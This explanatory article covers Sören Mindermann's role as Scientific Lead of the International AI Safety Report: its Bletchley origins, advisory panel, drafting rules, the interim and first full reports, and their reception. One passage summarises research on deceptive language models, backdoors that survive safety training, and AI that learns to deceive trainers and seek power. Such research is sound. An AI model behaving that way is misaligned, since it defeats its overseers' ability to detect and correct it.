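# Sören Mindermann as Scientific Lead of the International AI Safety Report

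## The commission from Bletchley Park and Mindermann's post

The International AI Safety Report synthesizes scientific research on what general-purpose artificial intelligence can do, what risks it carries and how those risks can be managed. It grew out of an agreement among governments at a summit in November 2023, and its Chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. Sören Mindermann, a machine-learning researcher who works with Bengio, was Scientific Lead for its first two publications. These were an interim report in May 2024, titled *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and the first full report in January 2025. By the reports' own count, 75 experts contributed to the first and 96 to the second.

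### What the governments agreed to

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models, whether deliberate or unintentional. They also committed to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and keeping it current as the models improved.

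The plan for a report came on the second day, in the UK government's statement *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023); the declaration does not mention one. The countries represented, which now included Mexico, agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the most advanced AI. Its writers were to summarise the best existing research and point out where more was needed, without producing new material or making policy or regulatory recommendations. The British government would supply the secretariat, and the report would appear before the next summit.

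The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) helps explain the demand for such a document. Participants complained that understanding of advanced AI was fragmented and incomplete, and they disagreed about which of its risks should come first. Some emphasized the dangers of misuse and loss of control, others the threat to democracy, human rights and equality. They could all support a text that summarized the research and left the choice of policy to them. The model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. Bengio (2024), in a blog post titled *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, names the IPCC as the inspiration and adds that the report makes no policy recommendations "as requested".

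As the summit's host, the UK chose the Chair. Its statement of 2 November introduces Bengio as a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, and gives no further reason for the choice. Bengio had already been an outside reviewer of a discussion paper on the risks of frontier AI, which the UK government (2023) published to prepare the summit's delegates. Another reviewer was Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is much more sceptical of extreme risks.

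The summit used the term "frontier AI", which included some specialised systems that could do serious harm. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) instead covers general-purpose AI. It defines an AI *model*, the trained mathematical core of an application, as general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks or if developers can adapt it to do so. An AI *system*, the finished product built around a model, is general-purpose if it is based on a general-purpose model. GPT-4 is a model, for example, and the ChatGPT app is a system. The tasks can all be in one field, so AlphaFold-3 qualifies because it does many distinct tasks involving the structure of biological molecules. Software for a single task, such as a program that only screens job applications, does not qualify. General-purpose AI also does not have to match human ability, unlike "artificial general intelligence",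 the usual name for a possible future AI that equals or surpasses people at almost all cognitive work.

### Mindermann's earlier research

Mindermann did a doctorate at Oxford from 2019 to 2023. Yarin Gal, who works on machine learning, and Allan Dafoe of the Centre for the Governance of AI supervised it, according to *Sören Mindermann*, a profile by Gal's research group, OATML. Oxford and the AI company DeepMind jointly funded the doctorate. Mindermann then became a postdoctoral researcher under Bengio at Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded.

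Of Mindermann's earlier research, the work on COVID-19 most resembles the later job, since an evidence synthesis also involves drawing conclusions for governments from incomplete data and checking how reliable those conclusions are. In 2020 Mindermann was second author of a paper in *Science* that estimated how well government measures had slowed the disease. The team collected the dates on which countries had closed schools, shut businesses or limited gatherings, and fitted a statistical model that linked those dates to national counts of cases and deaths. Closing all schools and universities, closing face-to-face businesses and limiting gatherings to ten people each reduced transmission considerably, while adding a stay-at-home order to these measures achieved comparatively little more. A companion paper tested how much such estimates depend on the structure of the model by comparing four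 structures, and found that some gave much more robust results than others.

Mindermann's AI research included work on deception in language models. One 2023 paper describes a lie detector that asks a model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and classifies the answers. *Sleeper Agents*, which Mindermann co-wrote with many others, showed that hidden bad behaviour deliberately trained into a model could survive standard safety training methods.

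Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Mindermann argued in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that AI systems more capable than people could come to pursue goals that conflict with human interests if developers train them much as they train today's models. Such a system might learn to deceive its trainers because deception earns a higher reward, and might form goals that persist in situations its training did not cover. It would then have reason to seek power, since power helps with almost any goal.

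*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* is a policy paper with 25 authors, Bengio listed first and Mindermann last. They argued that companies were moving towards AI that acts on its own, and that the dangers included large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control. They judged society's response inadequate given how fast AI might advance, and existing governance too weak to prevent recklessness. They proposed a plan that combined technical safety research with new governance. A first version circulated in 2023, the year of the Bletchley summit.

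### Who did what

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, a short set of principles and procedures published on 1 February 2024, sets out the formal division of labour. The Chair is ultimately responsible for the report's scope, writers and content, including the wording, and makes the final decision on each. The Chair appoints a writing group to draft the text, and senior advisers, who are established experts, to give the writers direction and advice. Governments and international bodies nominate an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts.

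The secretariat handles administration and helps edit the text. Its staff collate the panel's comments, coordinate the resulting edits, and advise the Chair on making the report suitable for policy readers. Most worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and a few at Mila. They included Ben Clifford, the report's project manager according to GovAI's *Ben Clifford*.

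These rules include neither a Scientific Lead nor a lead writer. Both posts appear only in the lists of contributors, where Mindermann's title differs between editions. The PDF of Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) lists Mindermann as "Scientific Coordinator", below the writing group. The web edition of the same interim report, last updated in October 2025, and the preprint edition both list Mindermann as "Scientific Lead", above the writing group. None of the three explains the difference. Most likely the job came first and the more senior title later, but the lists alone cannot show whether the duties grew with the title.

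Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center was lead writer for both publications. The interim report lists Privitera in the writing group, with the post in brackets after the name. By January 2025, Scientific Lead and lead writer had separate headings, in that order, above a writing group of 28.

### What is known of the Scientific Lead's work

The front matter of Bengio's first full report directs general enquiries to the secretariat and says that enquiries about the report's content "should also be sent to the Scientific Lead". The interim report has no such line. So by January 2025 Mindermann, rather than the lead writer, was responsible for answering readers' questions about the science. That fits with Mindermann looking after the accuracy of the content and the lead writer looking after the drafting, although no published document describes their roles that way.

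The citation for the *International AI Safety Report* lists Bengio first, Mindermann second and Privitera third, followed by the writing group and then the senior advisers, each group in alphabetical order. The first three are clearly set apart from the rest. But those three are also in alphabetical order, so being listed second does not by itself show that Mindermann contributed more than Privitera.

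Mindermann described the role briefly on Bluesky the day the full report came out, writing of being "proud to have served as the Scientific Lead" under Bengio. The post describes the task as weighing the research on what AI can do, what dangers it brings and how to reduce them, with researchers from around the world and experts from 33 governments. Biographies by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Sören Mindermann*, and by a Singapore conference, SCAI's *Sören Mindermann* (2025), give the title and the tie to Bengio but don't describe the work. In a blog post on the interim report, Bengio thanks "an amazing team of dedicated collaborators" without naming any of them.

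No first-hand account of the daily work by Mindermann, Privitera or Bengio appears to be public. It is therefore unclear who chose the sources for each chapter, who settled disagreements between writers, or how often the Chair overruled a draft. Mindermann stayed involved in the project, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists him among its contributors as Scientific Adviser to the Chair for its planning phase.

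### Could they be neutral?

The rules of February 2024 call for objectivity, impartiality and neutrality on policy. Yet the Chair and the Scientific Lead had both signed a paper that called the world's response to AI inadequate and proposed remedies. Both kept speaking out after they were appointed. In July 2024, between the interim and full reports, Bengio told an interviewer for TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* that he was spending much of his time on "political questions, regulation, talking to the media" and on talking to governments. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, a post written after the interim report, he complained that people were still not taking the extreme risks "seriously enough". Mindermann spoke out less, but in December 2024, some weeks before the full report came out, he posted that the EU's AI Office needed more staff to enforce the bloc's AI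 law.

A report that makes no recommendations can still favour one view through its choice of studies, the space it gives each risk and the adjectives it uses, and the Chair had the last word on all of these. The senior advisers do not fully remove this worry, because five of them on the full report (Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang) also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks*.

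However, the contributors included people who reject much of that paper's outlook and were unlikely to simply agree with the Chair. Narayanan was a senior adviser on both publications. Sayash Kapoor, his doctoral student at Princeton and co-author of the book *AI Snake Oil*, joined the writing group for the full report. In July 2024, while the work was under way, Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay titled "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy".

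According to Ali, in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, Kapoor led the section on open models, which anyone can download. He argued there for judging them by their *marginal* risk, the danger they add to what existing technology already makes possible. His example was a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that used a language model to gather information for making a bioweapon. Kapoor said all of that information was also on Wikipedia. The full report's executive summary describes a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk is the right measure for open models. Kapoor told Ali that much of the report's value lay in bringing together experts with "wildly different opinions" and laying out where they disagreed.

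The report's contributors seem to have had a range of concerns. Only one of its thirteen chapters on particular risks is about loss of control, and others cover bias, privacy, copyright, jobs and the environment. Bengio has tried to keep his role as Chair separate from his own views as a researcher. In *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview with the AI policy news site Transformer, he gave some answers as Chair and others expressly as a researcher. One of the views he gave as a researcher was that an international agreement is in countries' rational interest.

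Kapoor's section was on open models. How much all this matters depends on whether the sceptics had equal influence on the chapter about loss of control, where they disagree most sharply with Bengio and Mindermann. Establishing that would require more than the contributor lists: the successive drafts of the chapter and a record of who asked for which change.

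## The advisory panel, its rules and the interim report, February to May 2024

### Who sat on the panel

Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and Bengio presented the Expert Advisory Panel on 1 February 2024, the day Donelan visited Mila in Montreal. The EU, the UN and 30 countries invited to Bletchley Park nominated the panel's 32 members, according to the UK government's press release that day, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*.

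The 28 countries that had signed the Bletchley Declaration filled 28 of the seats. The other two countries on the panel were New Zealand and Mexico. New Zealand is on the UK government's list of confirmed summit attendees, *AI Safety Summit*, but didn't join the declaration until October 2024. Mexico is not on that list or among the declaration's signatories, although it supported the statement from the summit's second day.

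Governments chose different kinds of experts for the panel. China nominated Yi Zeng of the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and India nominated Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras. The United States chose Saif Khan, an official at the Department of Commerce. Canada and Britain named their chief scientific advisers, Mona Nemer and Angela McLean. Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony, and the UN nominated its technology envoy, Amandeep Gill.

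Some members also spoke for people who had no seat on the panel. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee and a senior official at the national research funder, described himself in Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) as a conduit between the report and Ireland's AI researchers. He named three of them, including Susan Leavy of University College Dublin.

The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, gained a seat before the first full report, bringing the panel to 33 seats. Individual members changed over time. By July 2025, Abby Warren, a Commerce Department lawyer, had taken the American seat, and Australia and the Philippines had yet to fill theirs, according to the official list of panel members. By then, members were also responsible for promoting the findings in their own countries.

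### From draft to final text

Under the rules that the UK government published on 1 February 2024, the panel meets at least twice for each report, with Bengio presiding, and comments on drafts. The secretariat collates the comments, and then Bengio and the secretariat try to bring the members to a consensus. If the members do not agree, Bengio decides. They then receive a near-final version, and any who still disagree may have their view printed in a footnote or an appendix.

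In the foreword to the interim report, Bengio thanks the panel's members for first shaping the report's scope and later commenting on the full draft.

Members have no vote or veto. The rules call for a process that is "open and publicly known", but they don't require the secretariat to publish the panel's comments or Bengio to explain why he rejects one. A member who is overruled can be sure the disagreement will be on public record only by asking for their differing view to be printed.

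Under the rules, the panel advises on the report but does not write or oversee it. Official descriptions sometimes gave it a bigger role. In the press release, Bengio said that the countries would "all have a hand in its writing". On its web page for the interim report, the British government wrote that the panel had overseen the work.

A separate rule covers disputes among researchers in general, whether or not anyone on the panel takes a side. The report should "clearly state where expert consensus exists", "acknowledge where and why there is disagreement" among experts at large, and describe both sides fairly. To explain why experts disagree, the writers have to identify the assumption or piece of evidence on which the two sides differ, as well as report what each side expects. These disputes belong in the main text, where Bengio controls the wording, while a panel member's differing view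 appears under the member's own name.

### How the climate panel settles its text

The IPCC inspired the AI report, but the IPCC gives governments much more control over the text. According to an IPCC (2024) fact sheet, governments accept the long scientific report as a whole, without discussing its wording. They go through the summary for policymakers line by line, and the participating countries must agree on it. The scientists who drafted the report take part to keep changes consistent with the underlying chapters.

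De Pryck describes these sessions in *Governmental Approval*, drawing partly on observation of IPCC plenaries between 2014 and 2022. A session usually takes a week. When delegates object to a sentence, the authors, seated on a podium, suggest other wording. If a few delegations are still unhappy, they huddle with the authors at the back of the room or in a corridor. If many are unhappy, a contact group takes over, chaired by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country, and it can negotiate for days. If that fails too, the governments can have the disagreement noted or delete the sentence.

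Governments nearly blocked the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level, this way in September 2013. *Changing climate change* recounts that large developing countries, including China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil, opposed the reference to cumulative emissions. One complaint was that a figure relating carbon dioxide to temperature ignored the other greenhouse gases. The passage was reportedly the last part of the summary to win approval. Elsewhere in the same assessment, governments fought over a graph that grouped emissions by countries' income, because it mattered for the negotiations for the Paris Agreement. Frustrated authors complained that the summary, which was meant for policymakers, had become the policymakers' own.

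In return, the IPCC gets governments that have a stake in the result. A delegation that has agreed to every line cannot easily dispute the science later in climate negotiations, although De Pryck describes how the United States tried. After approving the summary of the report on 1.5 degrees of warming, it had a statement added to the minutes saying that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings.

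The procedure is also slow. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) write that an IPCC assessment usually takes five to seven years and that 195 states approve the summary. It takes so long partly because of its scale. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* reports 782 authors and almost 200,000 review comments. AI changes too fast for this timetable. In 2019 the best language model could not reliably write a coherent paragraph. An assessment begun that year would have appeared in 2024 at the earliest, when models were scoring highly on university entrance exams.

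A scientist had final control over the AI report's text, which made the work faster and meant that no government could remove a finding it disliked. But no government has to endorse the text, and the interim report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the governments that supported it. Pouget and colleagues also criticised the British government for setting the rules alone and giving the Chair full editorial control, in a process that involved only a few dozen countries, most of them rich. They argued that policymakers who help draft a text are more likely to accept it, even if their involvement slows the work and can dilute the findings.

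They proposed two reports. The UN would run a slow, broad assessment that governments helped to write, and independent scientists would keep producing a narrower one on advanced AI at least once a year. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, one of the paper's many authors, had also been in the interim report's writing group, so the proposal did not come entirely from outsiders.

The UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, which the same paper describes, may be a closer parallel than the IPCC. Governments supply it with data and review its drafts but do not approve its reports. Pouget and colleagues doubted that this arrangement would work as well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions.

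Britain's decision not to require line-by-line approval by governments was probably the only practical one for a report due in six months. Such approval would also have let the United States and China each hold up any sentence about a technology in which they are rivals. The drawback is that governments have not committed themselves to the report in advance, so they have to be persuaded on its merits.

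### Six months of drafting

The British government published the interim report on 17 May 2024, about six months after the Bletchley summit and fifteen weeks after the panel was announced. Bengio presented it at the next summit, in Seoul, a few days later.

Most of the 75 experts did not draft any of the interim report. The contributor list has 32 panel members, 26 senior advisers and a writing group of 16. These add up to 74, so the official total of 75 could include Bengio or Mindermann, but not both. The report does not explain how the total was reached.

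Bengio kept representatives of the private sector, including AI companies, out of the drafting to avoid conflicts of interest. In a closing note, he says the input came from the writers, the senior advisers, specialists on particular sections and a very small number of civil society organisations.

The exclusion barred the companies' people but not their research, which makes up much of the literature on advanced AI. The reference list marks a source with an asterisk if an AI company published it, or if it is a preprint and at least half of its authors work for such companies. The exclusion also did not apply to the advisory panel, where Japan had placed a Sony executive. Because of the exclusion, the writers could not use what companies knew but had not published, a gap that Pouget and colleagues pointed out. The UK government notes that the secretariat brought in industry reviewers for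 the first full report.

Much important AI research first appears as preprints or company reports that no journal has reviewed. The rules allowed the writers to cite such work as long as it was of high quality, and the interim report lists criteria for deciding that:

- The work makes an original contribution that advances the field.
- It engages thoroughly with the existing literature and interprets it accurately.
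- It discusses possible objections to its claims in good faith.
- It describes its methods clearly and examines the choice of methods critically.
- It states the limits of those methods.
- It has been influential among scientists.

A good journal reviewer would check most of these things, but influence is different. A paper can be widely cited because a famous laboratory wrote it, and new or unfashionable work may not have found readers yet. The writers did not apply every criterion to every reference. They cite Midjourney's user documentation and Meta's Llama 3 web page, neither of which is research, but only as evidence that the products exist. How the team settled doubtful cases, and whether Mindermann had a special role, is not public.

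### The passage on jobs

The section on the labour market is a good test of the rule on disagreement, because economists' views differed widely. It opens with estimates that general-purpose AI could affect 60% of current jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. A job counts as affected whether AI replaces much of the work or helps the worker do it, so the estimates don't show whether employment will fall.

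Some economists thought it likely that new kinds of work would make up for jobs lost to AI, as in earlier waves of automation. As evidence, the section states that over 60% of people employed in 2018 had job titles unknown in 1940. Others considered it "plausible or even likely" that AI would displace workers faster than new jobs appeared, especially if developers set out to replace people rather than assist them. Many economists expected modest effects on the wider economy over the next decade, while some expected substantial ones within five to ten years. Economists regarded the most extreme scenarios, in which demand for human labour collapses, as "relatively fringe".

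The section then gives reasons for the split. Nobody knew how quickly AI would improve or how long businesses would take to adopt it. Some AI researchers thought it possible that systems would match or surpass human experts in almost any cognitive task. The few economists who had studied that possibility found that it could make wages collapse across many sectors. Much of the disagreement about jobs therefore seems to come from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do, which can lead two economists to opposite conclusions even when they use the same model of the labour market.

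So the writers explained why experts disagreed, as the rule required, but they were less precise about how many held each view. The section uses only "many" and "some", with no count of economists for either. In the body of the section, "some economists" think it likely that new work will offset the losses. In the box of key points above it, "many economists" expect that it *could* do so, partly or completely. The two statements are compatible, since the one in the box claims less, but a minister who reads only the box comes away more reassured.

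### Ireland's two objections

The interim report includes two differing views, both from Seoighe. In the first, he objected that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". He acknowledged that the text describes the future of AI as open, but worried that its language could still leave readers thinking the outlook was bleak "no matter what steps are taken", which would reduce the report's effect on policymakers.

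The interim report was gloomy partly because its assignment was to identify risks and ways to reduce them. It states that it does not try to assess AI's benefits comprehensively. But Seoighe's point was that a document about risks can still make the remedies seem more or less hopeful. The executive summary gives him some support. According to its heading on technical safeguards, several approaches can help but none "provides strong assurances or guarantees against harm", which was accurate but discouraging.

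In his second view, he asked that future editions assess how generative AI affects the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, and that they cover regulation as well as technical solutions. He also wanted them to explain how human-rights assessments can reduce risks before anyone builds or deploys an AI system, and called their absence a significant omission. The interim report had a section on disinformation but none on education or human rights. It also left out policy interventions and kept to technical methods, though the rules did not require this, since they forbid recommending a policy but not describing one.

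Seoighe told Silicon Republic in January 2025 that the UK team had, "in fairness", dealt with the objection about rights in later versions. Leavy, who works on AI ethics, joined the writing group for the first full report. By then Seoighe was describing the report's purpose as finding out "what can go wrong".

The other 31 members published no objections. They may have agreed with the text, or have won the changes they wanted before the final draft. They may also have preferred not to object in public, as IPCC delegates often do. De Pryck found that those delegates were reluctant to be named in a summary and usually asked for their reservations to be recorded in the session's minutes. The AI panel has published no minutes, so the scarcity of published objections is weak evidence of consensus.

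### Bengio's list for the next edition

In the closing note, Bengio wrote that he was satisfied with how the interim report had weighed the evidence, given the time available. But he said readers should expect the next report to draw on more research, summarize the state of the science more concisely and with more nuance, and in some cases be more explicit about how convincing a study is, given its methods. The interim report's section on jobs would have benefited from this last change, because it cites surveys, simulations and economic theory side by side and seldom indicates which deserves the most trust.

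Bengio also invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence, now that the interim report was out. He promised more on AI's environmental impact and wanted more on the "AI divide", the gap between the few countries that develop advanced AI and the many that do not. The next report would also define more clearly which types of AI it covered. He expected these aims to compete, since covering more subjects would leave less room to examine each one. His list did not include the report's tone or human-rights assessments. He offered it as a set of examples and left the contributing experts to decide together what mattered most.

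## The first full report, May 2024 to January 2025

The writers had a little over six months to turn the interim report into a full one. During that time, Bengio enlarged the team, brought in companies and civil society groups as reviewers, and had the text reorganised for policymakers. The writers stopped adding new evidence on 5 December 2024, and the British government published the full report on 29 January 2025.

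### More contributors and outside reviewers

The contributor list in Bengio's first full report includes all 15 of Privitera's fellow writers on the interim report and 13 newcomers. Some of the newcomers suited the gaps that Bengio had named in May. Emma Strubell of Carnegie Mellon University, for instance, was known for research on language models' energy use. The number of senior advisers rose from 26 to 32. New advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Susan Leavy, who appears in the final list as an adviser, not a writer.

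The writers, the advisers, the 33 panel members, Bengio, Mindermann and Privitera add up to exactly 96, which makes this total easier to follow than the interim report's 75. The UK government's web page for the edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), rounds the number up to 100. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) implies that governments and international bodies nominated all 96, but they nominated only the panel.

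Outside review was the bigger change. Bengio had kept AI companies out of the drafting of the interim report, but in his closing note to it he said he now wanted to hear from them because they had driven most recent advances in AI and also did research on assessing and reducing its risks. Fourteen companies reviewed the full report, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. OpenAI is not listed among them, and the report gives no reason.

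Nineteen civil society organisations also took part in the review, including RAND, the Royal Society, the Mozilla Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Three of them (the Alan Turing Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Carnegie Endowment) also had staff among the writers or senior advisers, so their review was not entirely external.

Reviewers could comment but, unlike panel members, had no right to have a differing view published. The independent experts, led by Bengio, kept "full discretion" over the content, so the companies had no control over it. On its web page, the government went further and wrote that there was "no industry or government influence over the content", but also that the Chair and writers considered all the feedback and "included it where needed". Read literally, these statements conflict, because a comment that changes the text has influenced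 it. Bengio credits the reviewers with making the report more comprehensive.

The report names the reviewers but does not reproduce their comments, so it is hard to tell how much they changed the text. The government's account does not mention the Scientific Lead, so Mindermann's part in deciding which comments to accept is also unknown. The review did not solve the problem of companies knowing more than they publish, which the executive summary still lists among the reasons the risks are hard to manage.

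### What changed on the page

Bengio had hoped for a more concise synthesis, but the full report was much longer overall than the interim report. Its conclusion begins on page 214, compared with page 83 in the interim report, and it has at least 1,366 numbered sources, up from at least 861.

To make this easier to use, the writers now set out the main evidence gaps and challenges for policymakers within individual topics. In the section on fake content, for example, the gap is a lack of reliable statistics, because banks hesitate to disclose that fraudsters have fooled them and people whose faces appear in fake sexual images often stay silent. The challenge for policymakers is to choose a proportionate response without knowing the size of the problem.

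Some of these passages come close to advice. The report points out that a government could not enforce a rule requiring watermarks (hidden marks that identify AI-generated text) on models that anyone can download and alter. A legislator would probably conclude that governments should avoid such a rule, though the report doesn't tell them to.

That example comes from the main new section, on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, or weights. The writers distinguish seven levels of release, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to those whose weights, data and code are free for any purpose. Open release lets researchers look for flaws and lets speakers of minority languages adapt a model to their needs. It also makes safeguards easier to remove. One of the largest open models of 2024 fits on a USB stick, and the developer can't recall copies once the model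 is released.

Marginal risk, the section's central idea, differs from harm to harm. In an early study, people with only the internet found information related to bioweapons about as often as people who also had a chatbot from 2023. Open image generators, however, had led to a significant increase in sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. The International AI Safety Report adds that if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than what already exists, a long series of acceptable releases could end with an unacceptable one. Companies or regulators therefore need to set a limit on the total risk before they start measuring how much each model adds.

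### The requests of May 2024

Most of what Bengio had asked for appears in the report in some form. Coverage of the environment grew from about one page to eleven. The section on the AI divide grew from about one page to four, though it concentrates on who can develop AI, while Bengio had been concerned with who benefits from it. The report is also more open about weak evidence. It cites a British survey in which women reported more fear of deepfakes than men, with a warning that the sample was limited and the findings may not hold elsewhere.

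Seoighe, the Irish panel member who had objected to the interim report's tone and omissions, got part of what he wanted. The chapter on risk management now mentions human rights impact assessments and calls them "highly relevant for AI systems of all kinds", but it gives them little more than a sentence and a table entry on those required by the EU's AI law. The report still has no section on education. The risk management chapter refers to regulation in several places but is still about technical methods.

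The writers seem to have taken his point about tone. They acknowledge in a new key finding that uncertainty about AI "can evoke fatalism", and respond that people's choices will determine AI's future. They also write a little more hopefully about safeguards, saying that the techniques are "nascent, but progress is possible".

The first full report has no appendix of differing views. As with the interim report, the panel members' silence is weak evidence that they agreed, and the contributors state jointly that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

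### How fast will AI improve?

The pace of future progress was one of the questions the experts disagreed on most, and it affects nearly every risk in the report. Both editions contain the same summary of expert opinion, that AI could advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly", but the details around it changed.

| | Interim report, May 2024 | First full report, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | Some experts think a slowdown "by far most likely"; others think extremely rapid progress "possible or likely" | Progress could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid" |
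| Computing power for training by the end of 2026, compared with the largest models of 2023, if trends continue | 40 to 100 times as much | About 100 times as much, and 10,000 times by 2030 |
| Improvement in training efficiency by the end of 2026 | 3 to 20 times | About 27 times |
| Can resources keep growing this fast? | Experts disagree about whether they can, and for how long | Probably feasible until about 2030, but not guaranteed |
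| Would that be enough for rapid progress? | Experts disagree | Experts disagree |

The last row shows the underlying disagreement. Developers had improved AI mostly by *scaling*, which means training models with more computing power and data. Researchers had found that a language model's error in predicting the next word falls by a predictable amount as these resources grow. This pattern, called a scaling law, had held as computation increased by a factor of a million to a billion. But it is an empirical observation and may not continue to hold. It also describes overall performance, so it can't reliably predict when a particular skill will appear.

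Some researchers think that scaling up and refining existing methods could produce AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. They point out that scaling has already overcome some limitations of early models, such as incoherent writing. Others think that today's systems rely at least partly on memorised patterns and lack common sense, a grasp of cause and effect, and an understanding of the physical world. They think further progress depends on conceptual breakthroughs, which are rare and could take many years.

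The International AI Safety Report cites evidence for both sceptics and optimists about whether AI models can reason. For the sceptics, it cites a study in which researchers added obviously irrelevant sentences to primary school maths problems. The accuracy of o1-preview, an OpenAI model released in September 2024, fell by 17.5%. For the optimists, it cites medal-level results at the international olympiads in mathematics and computer science, on problems whose solutions the models had not seen in training. It adds that a model may memorise in some cases and reason in others, so evidence of memorisation doesn't rule out reasoning.

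The International AI Safety Report tells policymakers to take account of all the scenarios, because "both expert opinions and available evidence support each of these trajectories". It does not combine these views into a median forecast or attach probabilities to them. An average of "slowdown" and "extremely rapid" would be moderate progress, which might be what neither side expects, and it would hide the fast scenario, for which governments would have the least time to prepare.

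The weakness of this approach is that hardly any outcome could prove the range wrong, and readers cannot tell whether most experts expected slow progress or only a few did. The more useful change between the editions was to separate whether resources could keep growing from whether that growth would be enough. New research on power supply, chips, data and the speed at which chips exchange information allowed the writers to be fairly definite about the first question. Much of this research came from Epoch AI, which employed two of the report's writers, so outside scrutiny mattered.

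By late 2024, developers could also use computing power for *inference scaling*, in which a model such as o1 writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, so that it can spend more computation on a hard problem. Two studies found that performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the computation spent, which means that each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the computation again. On MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving, AI systems scored about 5% in 2021. The best score in the interim report was 84.3%, and o1 reached 94.8%. The writers considered inference scaling a possible way to keep improving AI systems if the returns from larger training runs diminished.

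### o3 and the Chair's note

Later in December, after writing had ended, OpenAI announced test results for o3, the successor to o1. It did much better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, scientific reasoning and abstract reasoning, and on some of them it outperformed many human experts.

Bengio addressed this in a two-page Chair's note at the front of the report. The main text stayed the same, except that daggers beside the affected passages refer readers to the note. Unlike the rest of the report, the note is partly in the first person. Bengio writes that o3 achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, "including myself", had until recently thought out of reach. He takes the results as evidence that progress "may remain high or even accelerate". He also cites R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025,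 as a sign that developers were reducing the cost of inference scaling.

He was cautious about what this meant for safety. There was no public information yet about how o3 performed in real use, and he wrote that its abilities might help defenders as well as attackers. But he told readers to remember, when reading the risk assessments, that AI had become more capable since the experts wrote them.

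The range in the main text was still consistent with o3, since it had always included extremely rapid progress. But o3 was evidence for the fast end of that range, and 96 people could hardly reassess the question together in a few weeks. Bengio could do so alone, because the rules gave him the final word. His note was more informative than the range, but it had less authority as a statement of what the experts agreed on. It does not indicate whether sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor shared his reading. It also seems at odds with the report's disclaimer that its contents do not represent the Chair's views.

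A consensus text about AI will therefore tend to be out of date when it appears, especially on the fastest-changing questions. Wide ranges keep it accurate for longer but tell readers less.

### Reception

The British government presented the report as a diplomatic success. On the day of publication, Peter Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that it showed "significant progress made towards an international consensus". In the foreword he signed with his French counterpart, Clara Chappaz, he instead emphasised that experts were "continuing to disagree" about where AI was heading and how much it would change. Both statements can be true if the consensus is about which questions are open.

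Milmo's (2025) summary for the Guardian, *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, began with jobs and reported that opinion on the risk of human extinction varied. Jackson (2025), in *U.K.'s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress*, led with o3 and the problem of having to act before the evidence is available. That lead came from Bengio's personal note, although Jackson attributed it to the report as a whole.

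Mila had said that the report would inform discussions at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. But the summit's official statement, in the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), begins with other priorities, namely the public interest, digital divides and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Alistair Knott remarked in *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*, his slides for a talk at Victoria University of Wellington, that the statement did not mention the report.

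Knott thought the report "really good on the science & engineering" but too vague to guide governments. He thought it could have recommended new laws, better funding for enforcement agencies and more work through AI safety institutes. He was particularly exasperated by a passage that explains that people who test AI systems need expertise, resources and access to information, but doesn't call for any of them. "Okay, so ask for these things!" he wrote.

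Bengio had in effect already answered this. In Idaho Business Review's *General purpose AI could lead to array of new risks*, a news story about the report's publication, he said the aim was to lay out the scientific literature "in a way that's digestible by policymakers", not to "propose a particular way to evaluate systems or anything". The writers avoided ranking the risks for the same reason. The governments at Bletchley had ruled out recommendations from the start, so Knott's complaint is about the mandate. It is still fair, because the report does little to help a government that already accepts the science decide what to do next.

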